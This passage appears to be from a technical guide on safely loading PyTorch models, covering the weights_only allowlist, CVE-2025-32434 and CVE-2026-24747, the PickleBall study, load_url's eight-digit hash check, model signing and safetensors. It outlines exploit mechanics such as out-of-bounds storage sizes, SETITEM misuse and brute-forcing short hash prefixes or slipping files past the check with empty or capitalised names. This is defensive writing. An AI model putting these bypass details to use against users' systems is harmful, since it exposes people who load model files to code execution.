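Restricted unpickling makes its checks before each call, whereas a programmer can inspect the result of load_url only after every call has finished. If the 500th instruction names a forbidden function, PyTorch has already carried out the first 499, but those could use only what was on the allowlist.

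### What the list allows

Numbers, strings, lists and ordinary dictionaries have their own instructions and don't need to be on the list. The default entries are mostly things that a state dict needs:

| Kind | Entries in version 2.6.0 |
|---|---|
| Python's own types | OrderedDict, Counter, set, bytearray, complex numbers, and the encode function used for bytes |
| Tensors and storages | Tensor, Parameter (a tensor that training adjusts), and the storage classes |
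| Descriptions of tensors | Sizes, devices, memory layouts, number types, and schemes for storing weights as small integers |
| Rebuilding functions | `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and 12 others |

Qin and colleagues copied PyTorch's list for use in DITTO and printed its contents. Most of the names are number types, including one-bit integers.

PyTorch's developers allowed a PyTorch function that builds a tensor from NumPy data, but left out NumPy's own functions. They explained in a code comment that "we don't have control over the numpy functions". If PyTorch had allowed those functions, NumPy's developers could have made one dangerous without knowing that untrusted files could call it through PyTorch.

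### Adding to the list

Suppose a laboratory saves its training settings next to the weights, in a class of its own called TrainingSettings. With weights_only on, loading fails with an error that names the class. A programmer who trusts the class can allow it:

```python
from torch.serialization import safe_globals

with safe_globals([TrainingSettings]):
    checkpoint = torch.load("model.pth", weights_only=True)
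```

safe_globals allows the class only inside the indented block. A similar function, add_safe_globals, allows it until the program ends or clears the list. The block is safer, but the whole program shares one list. If a web server loads another customer's file in a second thread while the block is running, that file can use TrainingSettings too.

Allowing a class lets any checkpoint create objects of that class and fill them with any data. This is harmless if the class only holds a few numbers. But some classes run code when Python restores their objects. For example, the text-file reader in Python's documentation reopens its file. If a programmer allowed that class, a stranger's checkpoint could make the program open any text file the program has permission to read.

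Allowing general-purpose functions is worse. If a programmer allows getattr so that a YOLO model will load, other files can also use it to reach functions that aren't on the list. Step 3 still prevents the pickle from calling those functions, but an attacker may be able to put one inside the returned object, in place of a method the program calls later. Kellas and colleagues include this kind of delayed attack among the threats a loader has to stop.

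A function can also be dangerous because it loads other data. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents how Megatron Core, a library for training large models, adds its own classes to PyTorch's list. It includes a substitute for a PyTorch function that loads a second checkpoint stored as bytes inside the first. The substitute applies weights_only=True to the inner checkpoint. Without that setting, an allowed function could load the inner checkpoint with no restriction.

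PyTorch's get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint function lists the names that a file needs but the allowlist lacks, without running the pickle. The list may be incomplete because some classes appear only during loading. PyTorch gives the example of NumPy's number types, where a user can allow every name on the list and still get an error about numpy.dtype. In the PyTorch forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, the user who posted it had allowed a NumPy function by hand, but loading still failed.

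People who meet several such errors in a row may turn the restriction off. PyTorch's error message makes this easy, since the first option it lists is weights_only=False, which "will likely succeed". The message also warns that this can let the file run code. A malicious file and an old harmless one produce almost the same message, but users can often distinguish them by the name of the blocked function or class. A checkpoint might reasonably contain a date or a NumPy array, but it doesn't need to import a function that runs system commands.

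### Code execution before version 2.6.0

On 18 April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a checkpoint could run code even with weights_only=True. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found the flaw, CVE-2025-32434. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), says that Zhou achieved remote code execution through torch.load with the restriction on, but it doesn't explain the cause. Withholding the details protects people who haven't upgraded, though it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the allowlist itself failed or some files got around it.

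OSV lists every release from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected, but the weights_only option didn't exist before 1.13, so in practice the flaw affected versions 1.13 to 2.5.1. The option was off by default in those versions, so the people who relied on it were careful users who had turned it on. Zhou writes in the advisory that everyone knew False was unsafe, so people used True to protect themselves, and that PyTorch's own security page described this as safe.

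Version 2.6.0, which introduced the safer default, also contained the fix and was already available when the advisory appeared. A program that set the option itself on version 2.5.1 looked as safe as one on 2.6.0, but a malicious file could take it over.

### Memory corruption before version 2.10.0

Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, disclosed on 27 January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes two mistakes in the restricted unpickler.

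One flaw concerned the instructions SETITEM and SETITEMS, which add entries to a dictionary. PyTorch didn't check that the object receiving the entries was a dictionary, although the 2.6.0 code does check for a list when handling the similar instructions that add to a list. Python uses the same notation for storing an entry in a dictionary and for changing a number in a tensor, so a pickle could use SETITEM to write into a tensor's memory.

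The other mistake was that PyTorch didn't properly check the size of each storage against the amount of data in the archive. It took the size from the label that stands in for the storage in the pickle, which includes a count of the storage's numbers.

In the small image classifier described earlier, the storage for conv1.bias holds six numbers, or 24 bytes. Suppose someone changes the size in its label to 450 numbers, or 1,800 bytes. If PyTorch uses that size without checking it, it builds a tensor that extends 1,776 bytes past the end of the real data, into memory that may belong to another part of the program. Reading that part of the tensor returns whatever is in that memory, and writing to it overwrites the contents.

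Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the official catalogue entry, gives it a score of 8.8, one point below the 2025 flaw. The scores differ only because the newer rating includes loading the file as a required user action, while GitLab's rating of the older flaw doesn't. Since both attacks require someone to load a malicious checkpoint, the lower score doesn't show that the newer flaw is less dangerous.

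Others disagreed about how serious it was. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to companies, rated it "Important", according to MITRE. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no attacks using it by 30 January, but judged that a successful one could give the attacker full control. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* calls it a "minor issue", and Debian's stable release still has PyTorch 2.6.0, which has the safer default for torch.load but lacks the fix.

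Users can also miss the 2026 flaw because of a mistake in OSV's records. People install PyTorch as a package called torch, and OSV's entry for the 2025 flaw uses that name. The entry for the 2026 flaw instead names the package pytorch and lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. A tool that checks installed packages against this entry alone would not warn about torch 2.9.

### Why a perfect allowlist wouldn't be enough

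An allowlist controls which functions a pickle can name. In the example with the false label, the pickle names only `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, OrderedDict and a storage class, as a legitimate checkpoint does. Removing them from the list would make every state dict fail to load, so no allowlist could block this file and still accept the legitimate one. The files differ in a number that the pickle passes to a permitted function, and PyTorch's compiled code causes the damage when it uses that number without checking it.

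Corrupted memory can lead to code execution because a running program keeps in memory the addresses of functions it will call later. If an attacker overwrites one of these addresses, the program jumps to the new address instead. This is usually harder than naming a function in a pickle, since the attacker has to predict what is in memory and where. Operating systems make that harder to predict by changing the memory layout each time a program starts, and a wrong guess may only crash the program.

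PyTorch's developers say they try to prevent memory corruption under weights_only=True but that it "might still be possible". In announcing the new default, mikaylagawarecki promised only that it would "incrementally improve the safety" of torch.load. Damage can also occur after loading. For example, a file may contain two ordinary tensors, one holding values and the other holding their positions. If the program combines them into a sparse tensor without checking the positions, it may write outside the tensor's memory.

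weights_only also doesn't protect against denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program unusable. The function bytearray is on the list, and if it receives a number, it creates that many empty bytes. A tiny pickle can therefore ask for more memory than the machine has. A website that loads strangers' models needs a memory limit as well as an allowlist.

An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a way nobody intended. Kellas and colleagues compare this to attacks on compiled programs that reuse pieces of the program's own code. In 2025 they knew of no such attack on restricted unpicklers for models, but they left open whether one is possible. A shorter list of permitted functions gives an attacker fewer to combine, which is another reason to add to it sparingly.

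### Flaws reported since

By early December 2026, Debian had listed eight newer PyTorch flaws, CVE-2026-136426 to CVE-2026-136433, and no Debian release had a fix for any of them. One of them, CVE-2026-136431, concerns load_state_dict_from_url, and its title classifies the problem as deserialisation of untrusted data. The most likely cause is that the function leaves weights_only off by default. If so, callers can protect themselves by turning it on.

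PyTorch's developers may not regard that default as a flaw. *SECURITY.md*, the security policy that came with version 2.6.0, warns that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code". It also states that the topics in its advice on using PyTorch securely don't count as vulnerabilities. This position is consistent, but it is awkward for a function whose purpose is to download a model and load it immediately.

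The other seven entries concern different loaders, including those for PT2 files (a newer format for exported models), compiled functions, and checkpoints split across many machines. An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-4538, is also in the PT2 loader. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) scores it at 7.8 and reports that an attack is publicly available, though it works only for someone who already has access to the machine. load_url passes its files to torch.load and doesn't use these loaders. But even with weights_only turned on everywhere, other ways of opening a file in PyTorch may not have the same protection.

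### How many honest files fail

Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's restriction refuses real models in their 2025 study of PickleBall, an alternative loader they built. They surveyed Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By March 2025, there were 16,661 such repositories. Those containing pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, including more than 400 million from repositories with no other format.

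The team then took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and used Fickling to list the functions and classes each file imports. This failed for 74 repositories. Of the remaining 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file that needed a function or class outside PyTorch's default list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

The 15.4% is an estimate, because the team compared names without trying to load the files. It may be too low, since a file can also fail by using an instruction that PyTorch's restricted unpickler doesn't accept. It may also be too high for load_url users who want only the weights, because a repository counts as failing if any of its pickle files fails, even one that doesn't contain weights. The study mentions that people who adapt a language model often publish their training settings as a separate pickle,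 which these users would never open.

All the failures came from just 36 functions and classes, many of them from large libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. Adding these 36 names to PyTorch's list might prevent most of the failures, but the list applies to every file that anyone loads, so a name added for one library's models would also be available to an attacker whose victim uses a different library.

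### A separate list for each library

PickleBall avoids this by giving each library its own list. A program that loads models from Flair, a text-analysis library, allows what Flair's models need but nothing that only YOLO's models need.

It creates the list by reading the library's source code, before anyone loads a model. Suppose a library has a class called TextClassifier, whose objects contain a tensor and a LabelList. PickleBall starts with TextClassifier and works outwards:

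- TextClassifier has no `__reduce__` method, so pickle will rebuild it by creating an empty object and filling it in. PickleBall allows files to import the class, and puts LabelList and the tensor class in a queue to examine next.
- LabelList doesn't have the method either. PickleBall allows it and adds the types of its contents to the queue.
- The tensor class has a `__reduce__` method that returns a rebuilding function. PickleBall allows files to import that function and also to call it.

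It stops when the queue is empty. This leaves a long list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that the file may call. For Flair, the first list has 1,186 names and the second has 62. The real Flair models in the study imported only 34 names and called only 6, and some of these aren't on the lists. The models therefore don't need most of what the lists permit, but the short list limits an attacker more than the long one does.

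Python code doesn't always state what type of object an attribute will hold, so PickleBall sometimes leaves out a name that a harmless model needs. It then puts a placeholder where the missing object should be, and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many models contain objects left over from training, such as optimiser settings, that they don't need to make predictions. Twelve of the Flair models loaded and worked with placeholders in them.

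Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. The benign models came from Hugging Face and belonged to 16 libraries. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. A benign model passed only if it loaded under PickleBall and produced the same output for a test input as it did when loaded without restriction.

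PickleBall and weights_only both blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the honest ones, or 79.8%, and weights_only loaded 157, or 62.3%. The difference comes from a few libraries:

| Library | Honest models | Loaded with weights_only | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
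| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

With weights_only, each library's models either all loaded or all failed. The overall figure of 62.3% therefore depends mostly on how many YOLO models the team happened to include, and the survey's 15.4% is a better guide to how often an ordinary user will have trouble. Someone who uses sentence_transformers, a popular library for comparing texts, may never see an error, because all 76 of its models loaded.

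Many of PickleBall's own failures have mundane causes. The YOLO files refer to the same class as both `yolov5.models.common.Conv` and `models.common.Conv`, but the allowlist contains only the longer name. Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but failed in use because the library opened a second pickle that needed a forbidden function.

The perfect score against malicious files is good evidence that allowlists stop the attacks people commonly upload, but it doesn't show how well they would work against someone with Zhou's skills. All 84 files work by calling a function that doesn't belong in a model, and any sensible allowlist leaves such functions out. None involves memory corruption, and the study deliberately excluded denial of service.

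PickleBall adds a median delay of only 0.42 milliseconds per model and takes about 14 seconds to produce the list for a typical library. But somebody has to produce a new list when the library changes, and the team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could read them. PyTorch's list is cruder, but it comes ready-made with the package.

### Programs that left the restriction off

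A restriction protects users only if the program they run applies it, and several widely used programs didn't.

vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, downloaded checkpoints from Hugging Face and passed them to torch.load without setting weights_only. At that time the default was False, so a malicious checkpoint could run code on the server. Corgea's *vllm* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-24357, and links to version 0.7.0 for the fix, adding that most models now use a format that isn't vulnerable. The new default in PyTorch 2.6 would have made the old vLLM code safer without any edits.

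timm, also known as PyTorch Image Models, is Hugging Face's collection of image classifiers. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that a malicious checkpoint could run code in any program that used timm to open it. The researcher Michael DePlante reported the flaw in February 2026, more than a year after PyTorch changed its default, and timm's developers fixed it in version 1.0.26.

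Flair's developers deliberately turned the restriction off by setting weights_only=False in the function that loads language models, so the new default has no effect on that function or on load_url. HiddenLayer's *Cloudpickle Load on PyTorch Model Load Leading to Code Execution* (2024), which is mainly about a similar flaw in the model-management tool MLflow, also lists the Flair flaw as CVE-2026-3071, published in February 2026.

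Flair's developers had a practical reason not to restrict unpickling by default, since none of the 18 Flair models in the PickleBall study loads with PyTorch's default allowlist. A user can force the restriction on through an environment variable, but then those models stop loading. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 while blocking every malicious file, so Flair could probably have kept its old models working by using a longer allowlist rather than having none.

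## What do checksums and signatures prove?

Restricted unpickling limits what a file can do, whoever made it, while checksums and signatures help a user check whether it is the right file. A checksum, such as a SHA-256 hash, shows whether the file's bytes match an expected value. A signature also shows who vouches for the file.

load_url can compare hashes if the caller sets check_hash=True. What a match proves depends on how many digits the function compares and where the expected digits came from.

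### How load_url finds the expected hash

The function reads the expected digits from the file's name. In Debian's copy of the code, the pattern for finding them is:

```
-([a-f0-9]*)\.
```

The brackets mark the part of the filename that load_url keeps, which is 11ad3fa6 in resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth. It compares only as many digits of the file's hash as it keeps from the name, so here it checks eight and ignores the other 56.

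The asterisk means "any number, including none", so the code doesn't enforce the minimum of eight digits in PyTorch's documentation. As well as the names described earlier, the last two in this table let any file through:

| File name | What load_url compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth | 11ad3fa6 | About one wrong file in 4.3 billion passes |
| model-.pth | An empty value | Every file passes |
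| resnet50-11AD3FA6.pth | Nothing, because the pattern excludes capitals | Every file passes |

For model-.pth, load_url hashes the whole download but checks none of the hash's digits, because the hash prefix in the filename is empty. Any download therefore passes the check.

The early load_url had the same problem with empty values. A copy on the website of Caffe2, a machine learning library that later merged into PyTorch, has the same pattern, so model-.pth would have passed even when the comparison was required.

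PyTorch later made the comparison optional for convenience. PyTorch's *A few hub improvements*, which describes the change, says that "many users don't have control over the naming" and that relaxing the requirement could save them from copying the download code into their own programs.

### What eight digits are worth

A hexadecimal digit holds four bits, so eight digits hold 32 bits and have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. This is plenty for detecting accidental damage. If a download breaks off halfway, the chance that the damaged file passes the check is about one in 4.3 billion.

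An attacker, however, can try many files. If an attacker takes over the server that hosts resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth, TorchVision's package still fixes the address, so the attacker needs a malicious file whose hash also begins with 11ad3fa6. Each attempt has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching. At a billion hashes a second, which a single modern graphics card can exceed, the search takes 4.3 seconds on average. The size of the file doesn't slow it down much.

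A dishonest publisher has an even easier task. The publisher might want two files whose hashes share the same eight digits, a harmless one to show a reviewer and a malicious one to serve later from the same address. Neither hash has to match a fixed value, so the publisher can make many versions and look for any two that agree. About 77,000 files form roughly 3 billion pairs, each with a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching, which gives the publisher an even chance of finding a match. At a billion hashes a second, hashing that many files takes less than a thousandth of a second.

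Longer values are much harder to match:

| Digits compared | Attempts to match a given value, on average | Time at a billion a second | Files needed for an even chance of a matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Instant | 5 |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds | 77,000 |
| 12 | 280 trillion | 3.3 days | 20 million |
| 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 5.1 billion |
| 64 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁶⁰ years | 4.0 × 10³⁸ |

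Sixteen digits are too few, because a thousand graphics cards would reduce the 585 years to about seven months, and a publisher with one card could find two matching files in about five seconds. With all 64 digits, finding two matching files would take one card about 10²² years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. These figures assume that the attacker has no better method than trial and error.

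Comparing the full hash requires no extra hashing, because load_url already computes all 64 digits. The eight-digit convention keeps file names short. The hash in TorchVision's ResNet-50 address is best treated as protection against damaged downloads and mixed-up files, though it would also stop a hijacker who didn't know about the check.

### Where the expected hash comes from

Even a full hash proves only that the file matches the expected value. If the same person supplied both the file and the value, a match doesn't show whether the file is trustworthy.

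Setting silent=True in onnx.hub.load, the ONNX helper described earlier, turned off its warnings about unofficial repositories and skipped the request for confirmation. NVD lists this flaw as CVE-2026-28500, with a severity score of 8.6, affecting versions up to 1.20.1.

The function also compared each model's SHA-256 hash with a list of expected hashes. According to GitHub's *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M* (2026), this check was "useless here" because the list was in the same repository as the models. Anyone who controlled the repository could upload a malicious model, compute its hash and add it to the list. NVD lists "Download of Code Without Integrity Check" among the flaw's weaknesses, even though the function did compare hashes.

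The maintainers removed the feature in version 1.21.0. They could have kept it and made the warning compulsory, but the hash comparison still wouldn't have protected users who accepted the warning. For the official collection, the comparison could at least detect a damaged download. It couldn't have stopped someone who hijacked the official repository, since they could have changed the list as well.

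The same reasoning applies wherever a program gets its expected hash:

| Source of the expected hash | Who could change it together with the file |
|---|---|
| An address that a visitor typed | The visitor |
| A list stored beside the models | Anyone who controls the repository |
| The publisher's download page | The publisher, or a hijacker of the whole site |
| An installed package, such as TorchVision | Someone who can alter both the package and the file server |
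| The program's own source code | Someone who can alter both the program and the file server |

load_url reads the digits from the address or from file_name, so check_hash can belong in any of these rows. In TorchVision's case, the digits come from a good source but there are too few of them.

### Writing the full hash into the program

A program's author can copy a file's full hash into the source code, which programmers call pinning. load_url can check a pinned hash if the author puts it in file_name:

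```python
SHA256 = "..."  # all 64 digits, from a source the author trusts

state = torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url(
    URL,
    file_name=f"classifier-{SHA256}.pth",
    check_hash=True,
    weights_only=True)
```

If the program reads the hash from a settings file and the entry is missing, SHA256 may be an empty string. The name then becomes classifier-.pth, which the pattern accepts, and every file passes. Capital letters in the hash also turn the check off, and some tools, including the one in Windows PowerShell, print hashes in capitals. The program should therefore convert the value to lower case and refuse to continue unless it is exactly 64 hexadecimal digits.

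A pinned hash stops a hijacker who changes the file after the author pinned it, and it stops a network attacker even over plain HTTP. It also makes the address unimportant. If a stranger buys the publisher's expired domain, the program will reject anything except the original file, and the author can safely download that file from a different server.

The hash comparison doesn't stop an attacker who can change files in the cache folder, because load_url skips it for cached files. To stop that attacker, the program has to check the hash itself immediately before every load, and the file must be stored where other users can't change it between the check and the load.

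Pinning also can't correct a bad choice of file. In *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), Nesbitt, a software developer who writes about package security, points out that a pinned hash shows that the bytes haven't changed but "can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes". If someone had pinned one of the Mir2k language models on the day it appeared, the hash check would have blocked the later version, with its instructions for starting the hidden program. But the first version already contained that program and would still have passed the hash check.

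The main drawback is maintenance. When the publisher corrects a fault in the weights, the program rejects the new file until the programmer updates the hash. This is often an advantage in research, since the same code keeps using the same model. But load_url's error message prints both the expected hash and the one it computed, so a programmer in a hurry can clear the error by copying the computed hash into the source code. If an attacker changed the file, the program will then accept the altered version.

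### What a signature adds

A signature lets a user choose a publisher to trust instead of pinning every file separately. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. The publisher then uses the private key to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but they can't use that key to make a new signature. Changing a single byte of the file makes the check fail.

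If a hospital publishes an improved skin classifier every month, a clinic that pins hashes needs a new hash from a trusted source each time. If the clinic verifies signatures instead, it needs the hospital's public key only once and can then check every later release, even one downloaded from a server it doesn't trust.

The public key needs a trustworthy source for the same reason a hash does. If the clinic fetches the key from the download server every month, a hijacker can replace the model, the signature and the key together.

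It also matters who signs. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts two ways of distributing software. Debian builds packages on its own machines, from source code uploaded by a vetted group, and signs the results. Registries for programming languages accept finished packages from anyone with an account. If such a registry signs the upload, the signature protects users from a tampered copy on another server, but a release uploaded with a stolen access token "gets the same signature" as a genuine one.

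Model hubs are more like the language registries. Anyone with an account can upload weights, and the hub can't rebuild them the way Debian rebuilds a package, because that would mean repeating the training. A hub's signature can therefore show which account uploaded a file, but not how the file was made.

### Signing all of a model's files

A model often consists of several files, such as weights, settings and a tokenizer, which divides text into the pieces a language model reads. Signing only the weights leaves the other files open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack that changes templates and auxiliary files after the publisher has signed the weights. According to the paper, signing and checking the whole release would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

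The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, covers all of the files with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the publisher first makes a manifest, a list of the files with the hash of each one. For the hospital's classifier, it might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

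```
model.pth       4be1...
settings.json   90c7...
labels.txt      d25a...
```

The publisher signs the manifest and distributes the signature as a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model files and works with any format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains the advantages of a manifest. A computer can hash several large files in parallel, and a user who needs only one file can check just that one. If each file had its own signature, users would have more to download and verify, and the files could get out of sync.

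To verify a model, the user's software goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the signature comes from a signer the user has decided to trust.
2. It checks that the signature matches the manifest.
3. It computes the hash of each file on the disk and compares it with the manifest.

The first step is easy to neglect. An attacker can sign a malicious model with the attacker's own key, and the signature will be perfectly valid. OMS's command-line tool therefore asks for the expected signer:

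```
model_signing verify classifier/ \
  --signature classifier.sig \
  --identity "releases@north.example" \
  --identity_provider "https://login.example"
```

The software should also refuse files that aren't on the manifest. Otherwise, someone could add a Python file to a folder of correctly signed weights, and a program that runs any Python files in that folder would run it. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject uploads with such added files.

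CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check would catch a file that someone had planted in the cache. load_url allows neither check, because it downloads and loads the file in one call and has no argument for a signature. A programmer has to separate the steps, for example by calling PyTorch's download_url_to_file, verifying the result, and then calling torch.load.

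### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher who uses the same private key for years has to protect it for years, because anyone who steals it can sign files as the publisher. OMS supports such keys, but it also works with Sigstore, a signing service that avoids them. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the process:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons.
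2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service, issues a certificate that links a key to that account for a short time.
3. The publisher's computer signs the model.
4. Rekor, a public log, records the signature.

The clinic needs to know the two values in the command above, which are the account the hospital signs with and the service that confirms that account. It doesn't need to keep the hospital's public key. The certificate soon expires, but the log shows that the hospital signed the model while the certificate was valid.

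A public log also makes misuse easier to discover. If a thief gets into the hospital's account and signs a malicious classifier, the log will contain an entry that the hospital didn't make. This helps only if someone at the hospital checks the log. Anyone who downloads the file before then will find a valid signature from the right account.

A signing service can have flaws, just as a model loader can. Sigstore issues short-lived certificates, which are supposed to limit the damage from a stolen login. *No, not RSA-2048*, from Chainguard, a company that sells secured software packages, describes a flaw in Sigstore that removed this limit. The flaw involved weak keys in Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and let someone with a single stolen login token keep signing permanently.

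Sigstore also doesn't record where a signed file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that if a publisher uploads one signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. This lets the clinic use whichever copy downloads faster. But a hijacker can also offer an old release with a known fault as the latest one, and its signature will still be valid. A pinned hash prevents this substitution. A program that relies on signatures must also check the version number, which the publisher must have signed.

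### Who signs models

The clearest example of regular signing is NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has used OMS to sign every model it publishes there. It describes NGC as the first major model hub to do so. Users can see a "Signed" badge on a model's page, or download the signature and verify the files themselves.

NVIDIA's examples of signed models include a version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Users verify models in the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published these files. It doesn't show that Meta made them, and users have to trust that NVIDIA started from the right weights. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from an NGC address. Users who download it again for every model depend on NGC to supply the right certificate each time. Keeping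 the first copy would let them notice if the certificate later changed.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype by Google and its data science site Kaggle that automatically signs each model when someone uploads it. Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity, gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, signs the model and displays the result, so the publisher has nothing extra to do.

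Automatic signing would probably reach many more models than a tool that publishers have to install. But in the Kaggle arrangement, the hub both confirms the publisher's identity and makes the signature, so someone who took over the hub might be able to sign as any of its users, though the public log would keep a record. CoSAI's statement that model signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or hijacked distributor altering a model is fair when publishers sign on their own machines and users know whose signature to expect.

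Signing still seems uncommon outside these projects, although good figures are lacking. OpenSSF calls the Kaggle work an experiment in one place and an integration in another, so it's unclear how much is in everyday use. Maruseac and colleagues called OMS "ready for adoption today" in June 2025, but the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, released that October, still labelled the tool alpha, an early version that may change.

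Getting more publishers to sign their models may take rules as well as better tools. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared signing on Hugging Face, Docker Hub, and the main registries for Java and Python packages. It found that good tools improved the quality of signatures, while requiring signatures increased their number. News of attacks had much less effect than the registries' own rules. Publishers who started signing tended to continue, so the hardest part was getting them to start. If models follow the same pattern, Hugging Face's rules will affect signing more than news of malware will.

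Even then, many load_url users would not benefit, because the old addresses in tutorials and software packages often point to research groups' own servers, where nobody may be left to sign the files.

### When someone converts the model

A signature covers particular bytes, so it no longer applies once someone converts the model to another format. This is a common problem with language models because many people run quantised versions, which store each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Usually someone other than the original publisher quantises the model.

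In principle, anyone could check the converted file by repeating the conversion from the signed weights and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether this is possible in practice. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no weights file. None of the remaining 198 recorded all the information their test required.

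For 148 of the 198, the original weights and any other data used in the conversion appeared to be available. But only 19 repositories listed the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, and none listed the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) or the type of processor.

These details matter because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055. If it rounds after each step, it gets 1.7 for the multiplication and then 1.8 for the sum. If it combines the steps and rounds only at the end, it gets 1.745, which rounds to 1.7. Some compilers combine the steps by default for some processors, and the resulting differences are enough to change the stored weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model with the same program and get files with different hashes.

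Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight converted files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they recreated one. After they added the compiler setting and the exact number format of each tensor, they recreated seven on one type of processor and five on another. The result of zero out of 198 therefore shows how little publishers record, not that the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no field for the compiler setting, so even a careful publisher would have to record it elsewhere.

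In tests, turning off the combined rounding made the main quantised formats come out the same on both types of processor, with no measurable effect on the quality of the one model tried. If publishers agreed on this setting and recorded their other settings, users could check many conversions themselves.

Having the converter sign the new file wouldn't solve the problem. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who secretly alters the model during conversion can validly sign the altered version. They also considered accepting small differences as rounding, but found that a carefully targeted change could pass as rounding too.

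load_url users don't normally load GGUF files, but they face the same difficulty when someone converts an old checkpoint to a newer format, or stores its weights at lower precision. The original signature no longer matches, and a new one shows only who did the conversion.

### Valid signatures on bad files

A signature can't show that the signer is honest. The dishonest publisher described earlier, whose classifier copies passwords, can sign the file and give everyone the correct public key. The clinic's software will confirm that the file is exactly what the publisher released, and torch.load will run the code in it if weights_only is off.

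A signature also doesn't show that the signer knew what was in the file. If an intruder alters the classifier on the hospital's computers before the hospital signs it, the hospital will unknowingly sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore advises publishers to sign as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again on publication. A user can compare the two signatures to tell whether the model changed in between. This comparison would not reveal that an intruder had interfered with the training itself, or that the classifier approves any picture with a yellow square.

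Publishers can also sign statements about a model, such as which data they used or how well it did in a test. CoSAI phrases these as claims "attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. Users still have to decide whether to believe A. If the claim turns out to be false, they have evidence of who made it and can stop trusting that publisher, though this doesn't undo any damage.

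Signatures are most useful against impersonation, if users know whose signature to expect. The owner of Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the repository that imitated an OpenAI release, could have signed its files under the Open-OSS account, and a "signed" badge would have made the imitation more convincing. A program that required a signature from OpenAI's real account would have rejected the files.

The website that evaluates strangers' models has no expected signer to check a signature against. The company could require every visitor to sign their model, which would give it an account name to investigate after an attack, but a visitor can open a new account in a few minutes.

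CoSAI suggests that an organisation's policy should also include rules unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on models in pickle format. Under such a policy, the clinic would reject a pickle file even if it had a valid signature from the hospital it trusts.

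## Do formats that hold only numbers remove the danger?

Banning pickle is practical only if people can store weights another way. The main replacement is safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to hold tensors and no executable code. It removes the easiest way to attack someone who loads a stranger's weights. But users still have to get the model's code from somewhere, and the weights themselves can be harmful.

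### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the three parts of a file:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. It is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data.
3. The rest of the file holds the numbers, one tensor after another.

For the small image classifier described earlier, the header could begin like this:

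```
{"conv1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [6, 3, 5, 5],
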